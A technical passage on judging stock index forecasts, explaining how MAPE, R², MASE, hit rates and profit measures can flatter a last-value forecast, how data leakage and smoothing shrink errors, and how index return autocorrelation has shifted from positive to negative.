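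A MAPE on index levels mostly reflects how volatile the market was. The one-day last-value forecast has a MAPE of about 0.4% when daily volatility is 0.5% and about 1.6% when it is 2%. A mediocre model tested in a calm year will therefore look better than a good one tested during a crisis. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a MAPE of 1% cannot be called high or low without a benchmark on the same series. The last-value forecast's error also grows with the square root of the number of days ahead. For an index with 1% daily volatility, it is about 3.6% at 20 days, which could still be reported as 96% accuracy.

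### Why R² and correlation approach 1

R² compares a model's squared errors with those of a constant forecast equal to the average of the test data:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

Suppose index levels in the test period have a standard deviation of 700 points and the forecast errors have one of 50. Then R² is 1 − 2,500/490,000, or 0.995. R² compares the forecast with a constant forecast equal to the average level in the test period. That constant forecast does very poorly because a random walk does not stay near any average, so any forecast that follows the index will beat it by a wide margin.

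R² also depends on how long the test is. For a random walk observed on n days, the expected variance of the levels around their own average is about n/6 times the variance of one step. With steps of 50 points, the spread is about 320 points over 250 days and 645 points over 1,000 days. The last-value forecast then has an R² of about 0.976 in the shorter test and 0.994 in the longer one, although the forecast is the same in both.

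The correlation between the last-value forecast and the outcome is also close to 1. The two have almost the same standard deviation, S, and their difference has variance σ², so their correlation is about 1 − σ²/(2S²). This is 0.9974 when σ is 50 points and S is 700 points. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, measured 0.9973 for the last-value forecast on the S&P 500.

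Correlation also doesn't measure bias, as Hewamalage and colleagues illustrate with a forecast that is always far too high. Adding 500 points to every forecast leaves the correlation unchanged, so a badly biased model can rank first.

A high R² on levels can even arise between two different indices. Vansteenberghe regresses the daily closes of the French CAC 40 on those of the Dow Jones from January 1995 to February 1999 and finds a high R². The Durbin–Watson statistic is low, which means that the regression's errors are positively correlated from one day to the next. Unit root tests do not reject the hypothesis that each index wanders like a random walk. The fit could therefore be spurious, because both indices may have drifted during the same four years.

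### Why the plot looks convincing

The one-day shift between the index and its last-value forecast is almost invisible on a printed chart. If the chart is 15 centimetres wide and covers 1,000 days, the shift is 0.15 millimetres, less than the thickness of most printed lines. If the chart is 10 centimetres tall and has a range of 2,500 points, a typical error of 50 points is a vertical gap of 2 millimetres. That gap is large enough to see, but the eye follows the much shorter horizontal distance between the lines.

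A forecast that copies the last value misses every turning point. When the index falls after a long rise, the forecast for that day is still at the peak, and it comes down only the next day. Plotted from a fixed origin, the same method gives a horizontal line that doesn't appear to follow the index at all. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that practitioners may mistake this line for a fault in the model, although it is the best forecast available for a random walk.

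More elaborate models can also produce forecasts close to the last value. In *Deep Learning Forecasting of the U.S. Aggregate Bond Index* (2026), a neural network and the last-value forecast give essentially identical lines on the raw levels of a US bond index.

A scatter plot of forecasts against outcomes removes the illusion of the shift, but over a long test of index levels the points still lie close to the diagonal, with a correlation of 0.997. Plotting the forecast change, f − P(t), against the actual change, P(t+1) − P(t), is more revealing. For the last-value forecast, all the points lie on a horizontal line at zero. A model with real skill would produce a cloud of points that slopes upward.

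### Three scaling traps

RMSE in index points gives the most weight to the dates when the index is highest, so it can rank models differently from RMSE in percentage terms. Suppose an index spends the first half of a test near 2,000 and the second half near 6,000. Model A has typical errors of 1% in both halves, or 20 points and then 60 points. Model B has typical errors of 0.9% and then 1.05%, or 18 points and then 63 points. Model A has the lower RMSE in points (44.7 against 46.3), but model B has the lower RMSE in percentage terms (0.98% against 1.00%). About 90% of model A's squared error in points comes from the second half.

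This scale problem is more extreme when forecasters compare methods across many series. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, cite Chatfield's re-examination of the M1 competition, where five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings. For a single index, computing errors on log levels largely solves the problem, because a 1% miss then counts the same at any index level.

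Log levels create the second trap if the researcher also divides by them. A percentage error needs data with a meaningful zero, as Armstrong and Collopy point out, and the logarithm of a price has none. Its zero is wherever the price equals one unit, so the MAPE depends on the choice of unit. For an index with 1% daily volatility, the last-value forecast gives:

| How the same index is expressed | Value | Natural logarithm | MAPE on the logarithm |
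|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 5,000 | 8.52 | 0.094% |
| Hundredths of a point | 500,000 | 13.12 | 0.061% |
| Rebased to 100 | 100 | 4.61 | 0.173% |
| Rebased to 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.15% |

MAPE on log prices depends on the unit of the price, so converting a fund's price from dollars to cents changes it. A study that reports a MAPE of 0.09% on log prices gets a figure about one-eighth of the usual error only because it divides a return by a log price of about 8.5. MAE and RMSE on log levels do not change with the unit, because changing it adds the same constant to the forecast and the outcome.

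The third trap concerns a measure that includes the last-value forecast by design. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE:

MASE = (model's MAE in the test data) / (last-value forecast's one-step MAE in the training data)

A MASE below 1 does not necessarily mean that a forecast beat the last-value forecast, though researchers often read it that way. The last-value forecast scores exactly 1 only on the training data. Suppose the index averages 4,000 points in training with a volatility of 1.25%, so that typical daily moves are 50 points. If the index averages 4,200 points in a calm test period with a volatility of 0.7%, typical moves shrink to about 29 points and the last-value forecast has a MASE of 0.59. If the index has instead grown to 6,000 points at the old volatility, the same forecast scores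 1.5. MASE also rises with the forecast horizon because it is scaled by one-step errors. At 20 days, the last-value forecast would score about 4.5 even if the index level and volatility were the same as in training.

Dividing every model's MAE on one index by the same number changes neither the models' ranking nor the ratios between their errors. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (Franses, 2015) defends the measure because it fits the standard tests of equal forecast accuracy. However, it is a mistake to treat 1 as the last-value forecast's score in the test.

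Dividing the model's MAE or RMSE by that of the last-value forecast over the same test days gives the right reference point, with the last-value forecast scoring 1. A model with an RMSE of 50.25, against 50 for the last-value forecast, scores 1.005, which is much more informative than an R² of 0.995. Hyndman and Koehler object that such a ratio needs several forecasts on the same series, but a rolling origin supplies hundreds. Dividing day by day and then averaging is a bad idea because on days when the index barely moves, the denominator is close to zero and one ratio can swamp all the others.

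### When errors are too small

The volatility of the index sets a floor on forecast error, so a reported error well below that floor needs an explanation. A reader can calculate the average absolute return from published closing levels for the test period and compare it with the reported MAPE. If only the daily volatility is known, 0.8 times that figure is a good substitute for the average absolute return, or 0.7 times to allow for extreme days.

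A model that halves the RMSE of the last-value forecast, from 50 points to 25, has predicted 75% of the variance of the next day's move. Even a 10% cut in RMSE requires predicting 19% of it. Anyone with such a forecast could trade on it very profitably, so a reported improvement of this size is much more likely to come from a mistake in the evaluation.

One possible mistake is to leak future data into the inputs. Suppose a researcher smooths the index with a centred three-day average before splitting the data. Today's smoothed value is then (P(t−1) + P(t) + P(t+1))/3, and anyone who also has today's and yesterday's closes can calculate tomorrow's exactly. A wrong time stamp can have a similar effect, for example by giving a model that is meant to forecast a day's close that day's high and low. The leak correlates the forecast's departure from the conditional mean with the unpredictable step,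 so the product of the two in the error decomposition no longer averages zero and the error can fall below the floor.

Smoothing the target lowers the error even when no future data leaks into the inputs. If the target is the average of the last five closes, including tomorrow's, the forecaster knows four of them. Using today's close in place of tomorrow's misses the target by a fifth of tomorrow's price change. The RMSE falls from 50 points to 10 and the MAPE from 0.8% to 0.16%, although the forecaster knows no more about tomorrow's close. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that removing noise from S&P 500 test prices can lower the reported RMSE by 10 to 20 points in this way.

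*Price predictability in limit order book with deep learning model* (2024) tests models that predict price changes in very short-term trading from lists of outstanding buy and sell offers. The target was computed from prices averaged over overlapping windows. The deep learning model was right about 65.9% of the time, while a naive rule that reused the latest known value of the averaged change was right 64.8% of the time.

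An evaluation can leak future data and still produce errors of a normal size. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested pretrained forecasting models in yearly versions whose training data ended at different dates. For US stock returns, versions trained on data from after the forecast date had larger squared errors than the version trained only on earlier data in 18 of 20 comparisons. Checking the size of errors is therefore better at finding future values in the inputs or a smoothed target than at finding future data in a model's training.

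### If returns are predictable

If some of tomorrow's move is predictable, the best forecast is the last value plus the expected change, and a model can beat the last value by moving in the right direction. Whether it does depends on the size of the moves as well. Chen and colleagues use an exact identity for replacing one forecast with another, which also applies when the forecast being replaced is the last value:

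reduction in mean squared error = 2 × average(actual change × forecast change) − average(forecast change²)

The first term rewards agreement with the market, and the second penalizes large moves. Suppose a model's forecast changes have a correlation of 0.05 with the actual changes, which have a standard deviation of 50 points:

| Typical forecast change (points) | Expected RMSE (points) |
|---|---|
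| 0 (the last value) | 50.00 |
| 2.5 | 49.94 |
| 5 | 50.00 |
| 10 | 50.50 |
| 20 | 52.92 |

The best size for the forecast change is the correlation times the standard deviation, or 2.5 points. At twice that size the model does no better than the last value, and beyond it the model does worse despite its real skill. Rankings therefore still depend in large part on how close forecasts stay to the last value, even when returns are slightly predictable. A model with no skill that forecasts very small changes can rank above a skilled model whose forecast changes are too large.

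At its best, this signal lowers the RMSE by 0.06 points. The MAPE is 0.80% with or without it.

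## What changes when the same forecasts are scored as returns

Scoring one-day forecasts as returns instead of index levels leaves every error exactly the same and changes only the benchmark for judging it. Many researchers prefer returns because a weak signal should be easier to see there. A correlation of 0.05 between a model's forecast changes and the actual changes, for example, barely affects the error on index levels.

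### One day ahead, the errors are identical

Suppose a model forecasts the logarithm of tomorrow's index level, and call that forecast f. The forecaster knows today's level, so the implied forecast of tomorrow's log return is f − ln P(t). Subtracting it from the actual log return gives

[ln P(t+1) − ln P(t)] − [f − ln P(t)] = ln P(t+1) − f

Converting a log-level forecast to a log-return forecast subtracts today's log level from both the forecast and the outcome, so the error doesn't change. The RMSE, the MAE and the ranking of any set of models are therefore the same on both scales. This also holds for levels and changes in index points. Going from points to percentage returns can alter a ranking, but only because it weights the dates differently.

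R² does change, because its denominator is the variation of the target. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, notes that switching from levels to changes leaves the one-step mean squared error alone but alters R². Take an index with a daily volatility of 1%, an average return of zero and log levels that have a standard deviation of 14% over the test period:

| Forecast | RMSE on log levels | RMSE on log returns | R² on log levels | R² on log returns |
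|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 1.0000% | 1.0000% | 99.490% | 0% |
| Last value plus a signal with correlation 0.05 | 0.9987% | 0.9987% | 99.491% | 0.25% |

Hendry uses the same point to resolve an apparent paradox, that the level of equity prices seems predictable while their change does not.

MAPE is not a useful measure for returns. The last-value forecast implies a return of zero, so its percentage error is 100% whenever the index moves. A constant forecast of 0.05% has an error of 400% on a day when the index rises 0.01%. MAPE may therefore jump from 0.8% to several hundred percent when a study converts its forecasts from levels to returns, even though the forecasts are the same.

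### Several days ahead, the ranking can reverse

The error in the log level forecast h days ahead is the sum of the errors in the h daily return forecasts up to that day. It is also the error in the forecast of the return over all h days, so models rank the same whether a study scores their 20-day returns or their 20-day log levels. The rankings can differ when a study forecasts several days from one origin and scores each day's return separately.

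Suppose forecast A misses the first day's change by +1 and the second day's by −1, while forecast B misses both by +0.8:

| | Errors on changes | Sum of squares | Errors on levels | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | +1, −1 | 2 | +1, 0 | 1 |
| Forecast B | +0.8, +0.8 | 1.28 | +0.8, +1.6 | 3.2 |

B scores better than A on changes but worse on levels, because its errors accumulate while A's cancel by the second day. Scoring levels penalizes errors that persist in one direction, and a wrong trend produces errors of this kind. With β = 0.1, the typical error of Holt's method is only 2.6% larger than that of the last-value forecast at one day, but about 43% larger at 20 days. Scored on each day's change along the 20-day path, Holt's method would look only slightly worse than the last-value forecast.

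The ranking can also reverse between the flat and sloping forecasts that these models produce. Suppose an index starts a year at 5,000, falls by 4 points a day for 125 days and then rises by 8 points a day for another 125, ending at 5,500. On daily changes, a forecast that climbs 2.5 points a day has a lower RMSE than a flat one, 6.0 points against 6.3, because the average daily change was 2 points, closer to 2.5 than to zero. On levels, the flat forecast has the lower RMSE, 289 points against 489, because the index spent most of the year far below the climbing line.

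Clements and Hendry (1993), in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors*, made this argument more generally. A linear model is the same model whether it is written in levels or in differences, but its mean squared error depends on that choice, so the ranking of two methods can reverse between levels and differences. They proposed a measure that would not depend on the choice, based on how the errors at different horizons vary together.

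For a two-day path, let V₁ and V₂ be the average squared errors on the first and second day's changes, and let C be the average product of the two errors. Their measure is the determinant of the matrix that holds these averages:

V₁V₂ − C²

On levels, the first error is unchanged and the second is the sum of both. The average squares become V₁ and V₁ + V₂ + 2C, and the average product becomes V₁ + C. The determinant is then

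V₁(V₁ + V₂ + 2C) − (V₁ + C)² = V₁V₂ − C²

which is the same number. Suppose that over many origins, forecast A has V₁ = V₂ = 1 and C = −0.5, while forecast B has V₁ = V₂ = 0.8 and C = 0.5. B has the lower total on changes (1.6 against 2) and A has the lower total on levels (2 against 3.4). The determinant is 0.39 for B and 0.75 for A on either scale, so B wins.

The journal published comments from twelve econometricians in the same issue, cited as Baillie, Diebold and colleagues (1993), *On the Limitations of Comparing Mean Square Forecast Errors*. Francis Diebold objected that no accuracy measure suits every purpose. Diebold and Lopez (1995) restate this in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, arguing that people make forecasts for particular decisions and that the right measure depends on how errors affect the person deciding. The example above supports this view. Someone who will sell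 on the second day cares about the two-day error, which has an average square of 1 for A and 2.6 for B. The determinant still ranks B first because B's second error is largely predictable from its first, but that doesn't help a seller who must fix the forecast on day zero.

In *Correspondence On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong and Fildes objected that whether a ranking stays the same across scales is only one criterion among several. Hendry partly agrees, calling this invariance useful but not compelling.

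The determinant is also hard to estimate from few forecast origins, a problem Clive Granger raised in 1993. Hendry and Martinez (2016), in *Evaluating Multi-Step System Forecasts with Relatively Few Forecast-Error Observations*, explain that the estimate is zero when there are fewer origins than horizons (or than horizons times variables, if the model forecasts several series). It is therefore zero for both forecasts in the first example, which has a single two-day path. A study of one index with a 250-day horizon would need at least 250 origins, and the estimate would still be unreliable with only slightly more. Hendry and Martinez propose a small-sample estimator that usually ranked the forecasts correctly in their simulations.

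Robert Engle and others have also criticized the determinant for giving too much weight to one-step errors. If the model's parameters are known, the determinant reduces to the product of the one-step error variances, so those errors determine the ranking at every horizon. Hendry and Martinez reply that this no longer holds when the parameters are estimated or the error variance changes. Both conditions apply to stock indices.

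Few studies of stock indices report the determinant. A simpler approach is to choose the target to match how the forecast will be used, such as the 20-day return for someone who will hold the index for 20 days or the next day's return for someone who trades daily.

### From log forecasts back to index points

Forecasts from a model fitted to log levels or log returns have to be converted back to index points before they can be scored in points. The obvious way is to take the exponential of the forecast log level, so 8.517 becomes about 5,000 points. If the log forecast is the mean of a normal distribution, its exponential is the median outcome in points, not the mean.

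The exponential preserves order, so a value with half of the outcomes above it still has half above it after the conversion. It does not preserve averages. Suppose the log return over the next year is equally likely to be +0.2 or −0.2. The average is zero, but an index at 5,000 would end at 6,107 or 4,094, and the average of those is 5,101. Gains stretch and losses shrink. With normal log returns of variance σ² over the horizon, the average is

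mean level = exp(log forecast + σ²/2)

SAS's forecasting software can give either the median of a back-transformed forecast, for users who want the smallest absolute error, or the mean, for those who want the smallest squared error. The tidyverts documentation for the R package fable notes that simple back-transformation usually produces medians, and gives a bias adjustment for users who need means.

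The two losses reward different forecasts. Raising a forecast by one point adds a point to the absolute error for every outcome below it and removes a point for every outcome above, so the total is smallest when half of the outcomes lie on each side. Squared error gives more weight to distant outcomes, which pulls the best forecast towards the long upper tail. With the absolute percentage error, a miss counts for more when the index ends low. For normal log returns, the best forecast under that loss is exp(log forecast − σ²), below the median. An index at 5,000 with a daily volatility of 1% and no drift in its logarithm gives:

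| Loss in index points | Best forecast, 1 day | 20 days | 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (RMSE) | 5,000.25 | 5,005 | 5,063 |
| Absolute error (MAE) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Absolute percentage error (MAPE) | 4,999.5 | 4,990 | 4,877 |

The correction from median to mean is a quarter of a point at one day and can be ignored. Even at 250 days, reporting the median instead of the mean raises the expected RMSE by only about 0.3%, because the spread of outcomes is about 800 points. But this choice can still determine the ranking of two nearly identical models. If one program outputs means and another outputs medians, the RMSE will be slightly lower for the first and the MAE slightly lower for the second.

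Average simple returns are higher than average log returns by the same σ²/2. At a monthly volatility of 4.3%, the difference is about 0.09 percentage points, so a forecast of one is slightly off as a forecast of the other.

### Out-of-sample R² and its benchmark

The usual accuracy measure for return forecasts is the out-of-sample R². Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, define it as

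R² = 1 − Σ(r(t) − r̂(t))² / Σ(r(t) − r̄(t))²

Here r(t) is the return in period t, r̂(t) is the model's forecast and r̄(t) is the historical-mean forecast, the average of all returns up to period t−1. Both forecasts use only earlier data. The ordinary R² instead compares the model with the test period's own average, which is not known in advance. A positive out-of-sample R² means that the model had a lower mean squared error than the historical mean, and a value of 0.5% means that the error was 0.5% lower.

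Other studies compute R² against a forecast of zero return, which makes the denominator Σr(t)². For one-step forecasts of the log index, forecasting a zero return is the same as forecasting the last value, and forecasting the historical mean return is the same as forecasting the last value plus estimated drift. R² against zero equals one minus Theil's U, which Diebold and Lopez define as the ratio of a forecast's mean squared error to that of the last-value forecast.

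The choice between the two benchmarks can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose monthly returns average 0.8% with a standard deviation of 4.3%. In squared percentage points, the zero forecast has an expected squared error of 4.3² + 0.8² = 19.13. A forecaster who knows the average and nothing else has one of 4.3² = 18.49, which is an R² of 3.3% against zero:

| Monthly forecast | Expected squared error | R² against zero | R² against the historical mean |
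|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 19.13 | 0% | −3.5% |
| Average return | 18.49 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Average return plus a signal that explains 0.5% of the variance | 18.40 | 3.8% | 0.5% |

The table assumes that the historical mean is exactly right. The 3.8% mostly reflects the tendency of stocks to rise, rather than timing skill. In monthly data, an ARIMA model with a constant can likewise beat simple exponential smoothing by about 3% in squared error simply because the smoothing forecast has no drift. In daily data, with an average return of 0.05% and a volatility of 1%, knowing the average gives an R² of just 0.25% against a forecast of zero.

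The historical mean is a harder benchmark than a forecast of zero only if it is estimated from enough data. An average of n returns has an error variance of σ²/n, so it beats zero in expectation when n is greater than σ²/μ², where μ is the true average return. That is 29 months with the monthly figures, or 400 days with the daily ones. A study that estimates the mean from only the previous 12 months sets a benchmark that is worse than zero, so a model can obtain a positive R² without beating zero. Campbell and Thompson estimate the historical mean from returns back to 1871, although some of their predictors start much later. They accept that this favours the benchmark, because a real investor would have had the same advantage.

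When returns are unpredictable, the expected R² of a fitted model is below zero. Campbell and Thompson credit this point to Todd Clark and Kenneth West. It holds because the model estimates an extra coefficient whose true value is zero, and the estimation error makes its forecasts worse. With n months of data, one extra coefficient adds roughly 1/n to the relative squared error, or about 0.4% when n is 240. An R² of exactly zero is therefore weak evidence that the predictor has some value, even though the model's forecasts were no better than the average. Judging whether the predictor has value, separately from whether the model beat the average, requires a significance test that allows for the estimation error.

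### Why an R² below 1% can matter to an investor

Campbell and Thompson compare R² with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average excess return divided by its standard deviation. The excess return is the return above a riskless interest rate. They suppose that next period's excess return is

r(t+1) = μ + x(t) + ε(t+1)

where μ is the average, x(t) is a signal that averages zero and the investor may or may not observe, and ε(t+1) is unpredictable. R² is the signal's share of the total variance. The investor chooses what share of wealth to hold in stocks, aiming for a high expected return minus γ/2 times the variance of the portfolio, where γ measures dislike of risk.

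Without the signal, the best share is the average return divided by γ times the variance. It is the same every period and earns an average excess return of S²/γ, where S is the Sharpe ratio. With the signal, the investor holds more stocks when x is high and fewer when it is low:

share in stocks = (μ + x(t)) / (γ × variance of ε)

The average excess return is then the average of (μ + x)² divided by γ times the variance of ε. Since x averages zero, the numerator is μ² plus the variance of x. Dividing the top and bottom by the total variance gives

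average excess return = (1/γ) × (S² + R²) / (1 − R²)

For small values, the signal adds about R²/γ to an average return of S²/γ. The proportional gain is therefore about R²/S².

Campbell and Thompson find a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.108 for US stocks since 1871, so S² is about 1.2%. One of their predictors, the ratio of ten years' average earnings to the stock price, has an out-of-sample R² of 0.43% in monthly data. The proportional gain in expected return is 0.43/1.2, or 36%. This adds 5.2 percentage points a year for an investor with γ = 1 and about 1.7 for a more cautious investor with γ = 3. The predictor reduces RMSE by only about 0.2%, which is too small to notice on a chart.

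Part of the gain is compensation for extra risk, because the investor with the signal sometimes holds a very large position. Campbell and Thompson therefore also calculate how much an investor with γ = 3 would pay each year for the forecasts if the share in stocks had to stay between 0% and 150%. Gains of half a percentage point a year are common before trading costs. The borrowing limit reduces the gain because an investor already at 150% can't buy more stocks when the signal is favourable.

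The same formula can help identify R² values that are too high to be credible. A monthly R² of 10% would raise the average return of the investor with γ = 3 by about 3.7 percentage points a month, and Campbell and Thompson advise being suspicious of regressions that would be this profitable. S² grows with the horizon, so larger R² values are plausible for annual returns. In their annual data S² is 11.8%, and an R² of 7.9% gives a proportional gain of 67%.

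An annual Sharpe ratio of 0.374 corresponds to a daily S² of about 0.056%. The signal with a correlation of 0.05 has an R² of 0.25%, so by the formula it would add about 4.5 times what the investor earned without it. This excludes trading costs, which are much larger for a strategy that changes position daily than for one that changes monthly.

### Directional accuracy

Investors often want to know whether the index will rise or fall. The hit rate is the share of periods in which a forecast gets the direction right. A forecast's direction is the sign of the forecast level minus the latest observed level. Some studies instead subtract the previous forecast, which for the last-value method just repeats the previous period's direction.

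Stock indices rise more often than they fall, so a hit rate above 50% is not evidence of skill. If the market rises on 54% of days, a forecaster who always predicts a rise has a hit rate of 54%. ARIMA models with drift behave much like this forecaster. Suppose the average daily return is 0.05%, daily volatility is 1%, and the model's forecast is the average plus 4% of yesterday's deviation from it. The model then forecasts a fall only after the index has lost more than 1.2% in a day, which happens on about one day in nine if returns are normal. It forecasts a rise on all other days, so most of its hits come from the market's tendency to rise.

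The last-value forecast gives no direction at all, so a table of hit rates cannot include it in the usual way.

Allan Timmermann and the econometrician Hashem Pesaran published a test in 1992 that corrects for the market's tendency to rise. If the market rises on a share p of days, and the model forecasts a rise on a share q, then a model with no skill is expected to have a hit rate of

H* = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

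The test compares the actual hit rate H with H*:

z = (H − H*) / √(V(H) − V(H*))

V(H) is the sampling variance of the hit rate when the forecasts have no skill, and V(H*) allows for the fact that p and q are estimates. In a long sample, z is approximately standard normal when forecast and outcome are independent. Suppose a model produces these results over 1,000 days:

| | Market rose | Market fell | Total |
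|---|---|---|---|
| Model forecast a rise | 335 | 265 | 600 |
| Model forecast a fall | 205 | 195 | 400 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is 53.0%, which is lower than the 54% from always forecasting a rise. But a model without skill that forecast a rise on 600 days would have had a hit rate of 50.8%, so this model did somewhat better than chance. The Pesaran–Timmermann statistic is about 1.4, below the 1.64 needed for significance at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Diebold and Lopez describe an equivalent chi-squared test on the same table, which gives 2.03, the square of that statistic.

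If a model forecasts a rise every day, its hit rate equals H*. The numerator and denominator of z are then both zero, so the test cannot be calculated. This is reasonable, since a constant forecast gives no information about which days the index will rise.

Real signals produce hit rates close to 50%. If returns average zero and both forecasts and returns are normal, a correlation of ρ between them gives a hit rate of 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. For ρ = 0.05, the hit rate is 51.6%. A reported hit rate of 70% for a daily index forecast implies a correlation of about 0.59, or an R² of about 35%, which would be implausibly profitable by the argument above.

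### Profit after trading costs

Diebold and Lopez point out that a good hit rate is neither necessary nor sufficient for profit. It is not necessary because profit also depends on the size of the moves. Suppose a model is right on 45 days out of 100, when the index moves by 1.2% on average, and wrong on the other 55, when it moves by 0.6%. Ignoring compounding, a trader who follows it gains 54% on the days it is right and loses 33% on the days it is wrong. A good hit rate is not sufficient because the gains may be too small to cover trading costs.

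We can estimate that cost for the signal with a correlation of 0.05. Suppose again that returns average zero, with a volatility of 1%. The trader buys the index when the forecast is positive and sells it short (a bet on a fall) when it is negative. The well-scaled forecast has a standard deviation of 0.05%, and its average absolute size is 0.8 times that. The strategy therefore earns about 0.04% a day, or 10% a year over 250 trading days. If the forecast's sign is equally likely to change or stay the same each day, the trader reverses the position every second day. Each reversal trades twice the capital, once to close the old position and once to open the new one. The average daily cost therefore equals the cost of trading the whole capital once:

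| Cost per trade | Gain before costs, per year | Cost per year | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.03% | 10% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.05% | 10% | 12.5% | −2.5% |

Borrowing to take larger positions does not change the break-even point, because it multiplies the gain and the cost equally. Up to a point, skipping reversals when the forecast is close to zero saves the trader more in costs than it loses in gains. Campbell and Thompson set aside the question of the best trading rule under trading costs as a complex problem.

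The profit should also be compared with the return from holding the index. At an average return of 0.05% a day, holding the index would have earned about 12.5% a year with almost no trading. A strategy that is usually long will earn part of that return even if its forecasts are worthless, so a profit in a rising market is as weak evidence of forecasting skill as a hit rate of 54%.

A forecast can have the same squared error whether an investor who follows it gains or loses money. Suppose a model forecasts a return of 1% and an investor buys. If the market returns 3%, the investor gains 3%, and if it returns −1%, the investor loses 1%, but the forecast is off by 2 percentage points in both cases. *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* gives this as a reason to judge predictors by portfolio returns, which carry no penalty when the market moves further than expected in the investor's favour.

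A drawback of scoring by profit is that profit also depends on the rule that turns forecasts into positions, the assumed costs and the limit on borrowing. A researcher who tries several rules on the same test period and reports the best one overfits that period, as does one who selects an ARIMA specification this way. Scoring by squared error involves fewer such choices, but the researcher must still name the benchmark.

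## Autocorrelation in index returns and which model can use it

Apart from drift, ARIMA and exponential smoothing can forecast better than the last value only if past returns help predict the next one. The simplest case is first-order autocorrelation, the correlation ρ between one period's return and the next. A negative ρ means the index tends to reverse part of each move. ARIMA can use autocorrelation of either sign, but simple exponential smoothing can normally use only negative autocorrelation, because most software caps its smoothing parameter α at 1.

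### What an autocorrelation is worth

Measure returns from their average and suppose they follow a first-order autoregression:

r(t+1) = ρ × r(t) + ε(t+1)

If returns have variance σ², the forecast ρ × r(t) has variance ρ²σ², so it explains a share ρ² of the total variance, and R² = ρ². An autocorrelation of 0.05 gives an R² of 0.25%, and one of −0.10 gives 1%. Even an R² of 1% would lower a typical error only from 50 points to 49.75.

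Estimating ρ from n past returns adds about 1/n to the relative squared error, so the model beats the last-value forecast on average only if ρ² is greater than 1/n. The autocorrelation must exceed about 0.03 in absolute value with 1,000 days of data, or 0.06 with 250.

### From positive to negative

Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, compared the variance of two-week returns with twice the variance of one-week returns. The ratio reveals the autocorrelation directly:

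Var(r₁ + r₂) / 2σ² = (2σ² + 2ρσ²) / 2σ² = 1 + ρ

The sample covered 1,216 weeks of US data from September 1962 to December 1985. For an index that gives every stock the same weight, the two-week variance ratio was 1.30, so the weekly autocorrelation ρ was about 0.30 and R² about 9%. The evidence of autocorrelation was much weaker for an index weighted by market value, like the S&P 500, and came mainly from the first half of the period. The autocorrelation was 0.42 for a portfolio of the smallest fifth of companies and 0.14 for the largest fifth, but it averaged −0.03 for individual stocks. Portfolios can still have positive autocorrelation if some stocks respond to market news later than others, because a move in the fast stocks then helps predict a later move in the slow ones.

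The positive autocorrelation in indices has since disappeared. Baltussen, van Bekkum and Da (2018), in *Indexing and stock market serial dependence around the world*, calculated daily autocorrelations for 20 major indices up to the end of 2016 and split the data at March 1999. Before that date all 20 were positive, and afterwards 16 were negative, seven of them significantly:

| Index | ρ before March 1999 | ρ after | R² before | R² after |
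|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.103 | −0.076 | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| FTSE 100 (UK) | 0.053 | −0.037 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| TOPIX (Japan) | 0.121 | 0.016 | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| IBEX 35 (Spain) | 0.153 | 0.004 | 2.3% | 0.00% |
| Russell 2000 (small US companies) | 0.273 | −0.062 | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| All 20 pooled | 0.094 | −0.026 | 0.9% | 0.07% |

Weekly autocorrelations turned negative for all 20.

Baltussen and colleagues link the change to index futures and index funds. When heavy buying pushes a fund's price above the value of its stocks, arbitrageurs sell the fund and buy the stocks. Their buying pushes up the index, which later falls back. Two findings support this account. The break in autocorrelation tended to come earlier for indices with earlier futures contracts. Japanese stocks with an unusually large weight in the Nikkei 225 also had a larger fall in autocorrelation once Nikkei futures began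 trading.

Index products are probably not the whole explanation. In *Autocorrelation of stock and bond returns, 1960–2019*, Lewellen (2021) finds that the daily autocorrelation of the US market fell from 0.258 in 1960–1979 to −0.049 in 2000–2019, and that the autocorrelation of US Treasury bonds also went from positive to negative. Stock index products can hardly have caused the change in bonds directly, so a broader change in trading may have contributed. The 2008 crisis does not explain the negative values, because Lewellen's estimates for 2010–2019 are almost the same as those for 2000–2019.

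*The Bounce Has No Direction* reports a more recent daily autocorrelation of −0.081 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, over 1993–2026. It puts this estimate 7.4 standard errors from zero, which matches the simple standard error formula 1/√n, but that formula ignores changes in volatility. Baltussen and colleagues allow for such changes, and their estimate of −0.076 for the S&P 500 is only 3.3 standard errors from zero, compared with about 5 under the simple formula.

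A few extreme days can create an apparent autocorrelation. *Robust estimation of the autocorrelation function via forward ratios* (2026) reports a significant correlation between daily IBEX 35 returns from 2019 to 2025 and returns two days earlier. The correlation disappears with an estimator that limits the influence of outliers.

A real autocorrelation can be too small to matter. *Detecting relevant deviations from the white noise assumption for non-stationary time series* (2024) examines 5,054 daily S&P 500 returns from 1980 to 1999. Standard tests clearly reject the hypothesis of no autocorrelation, but the largest deviation from zero that the paper's own method can establish is 0.029, which corresponds to an R² of 0.08%.

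### Stale prices

Part of the old positive autocorrelation came from the way publishers calculate an index. They use each stock's latest trade price, which may predate the latest news. Suppose shares that make up a tenth of an index always trade a day late, and news arrives that raises the value of every stock by 1%. An index at 5,000 closes at 5,045 today and reaches 5,050 tomorrow, when the late shares trade. If m(t) is the market's true return on day t, the published return is 0.9 × m(t) + 0.1 × m(t−1). With unpredictable true returns, its autocorrelation is

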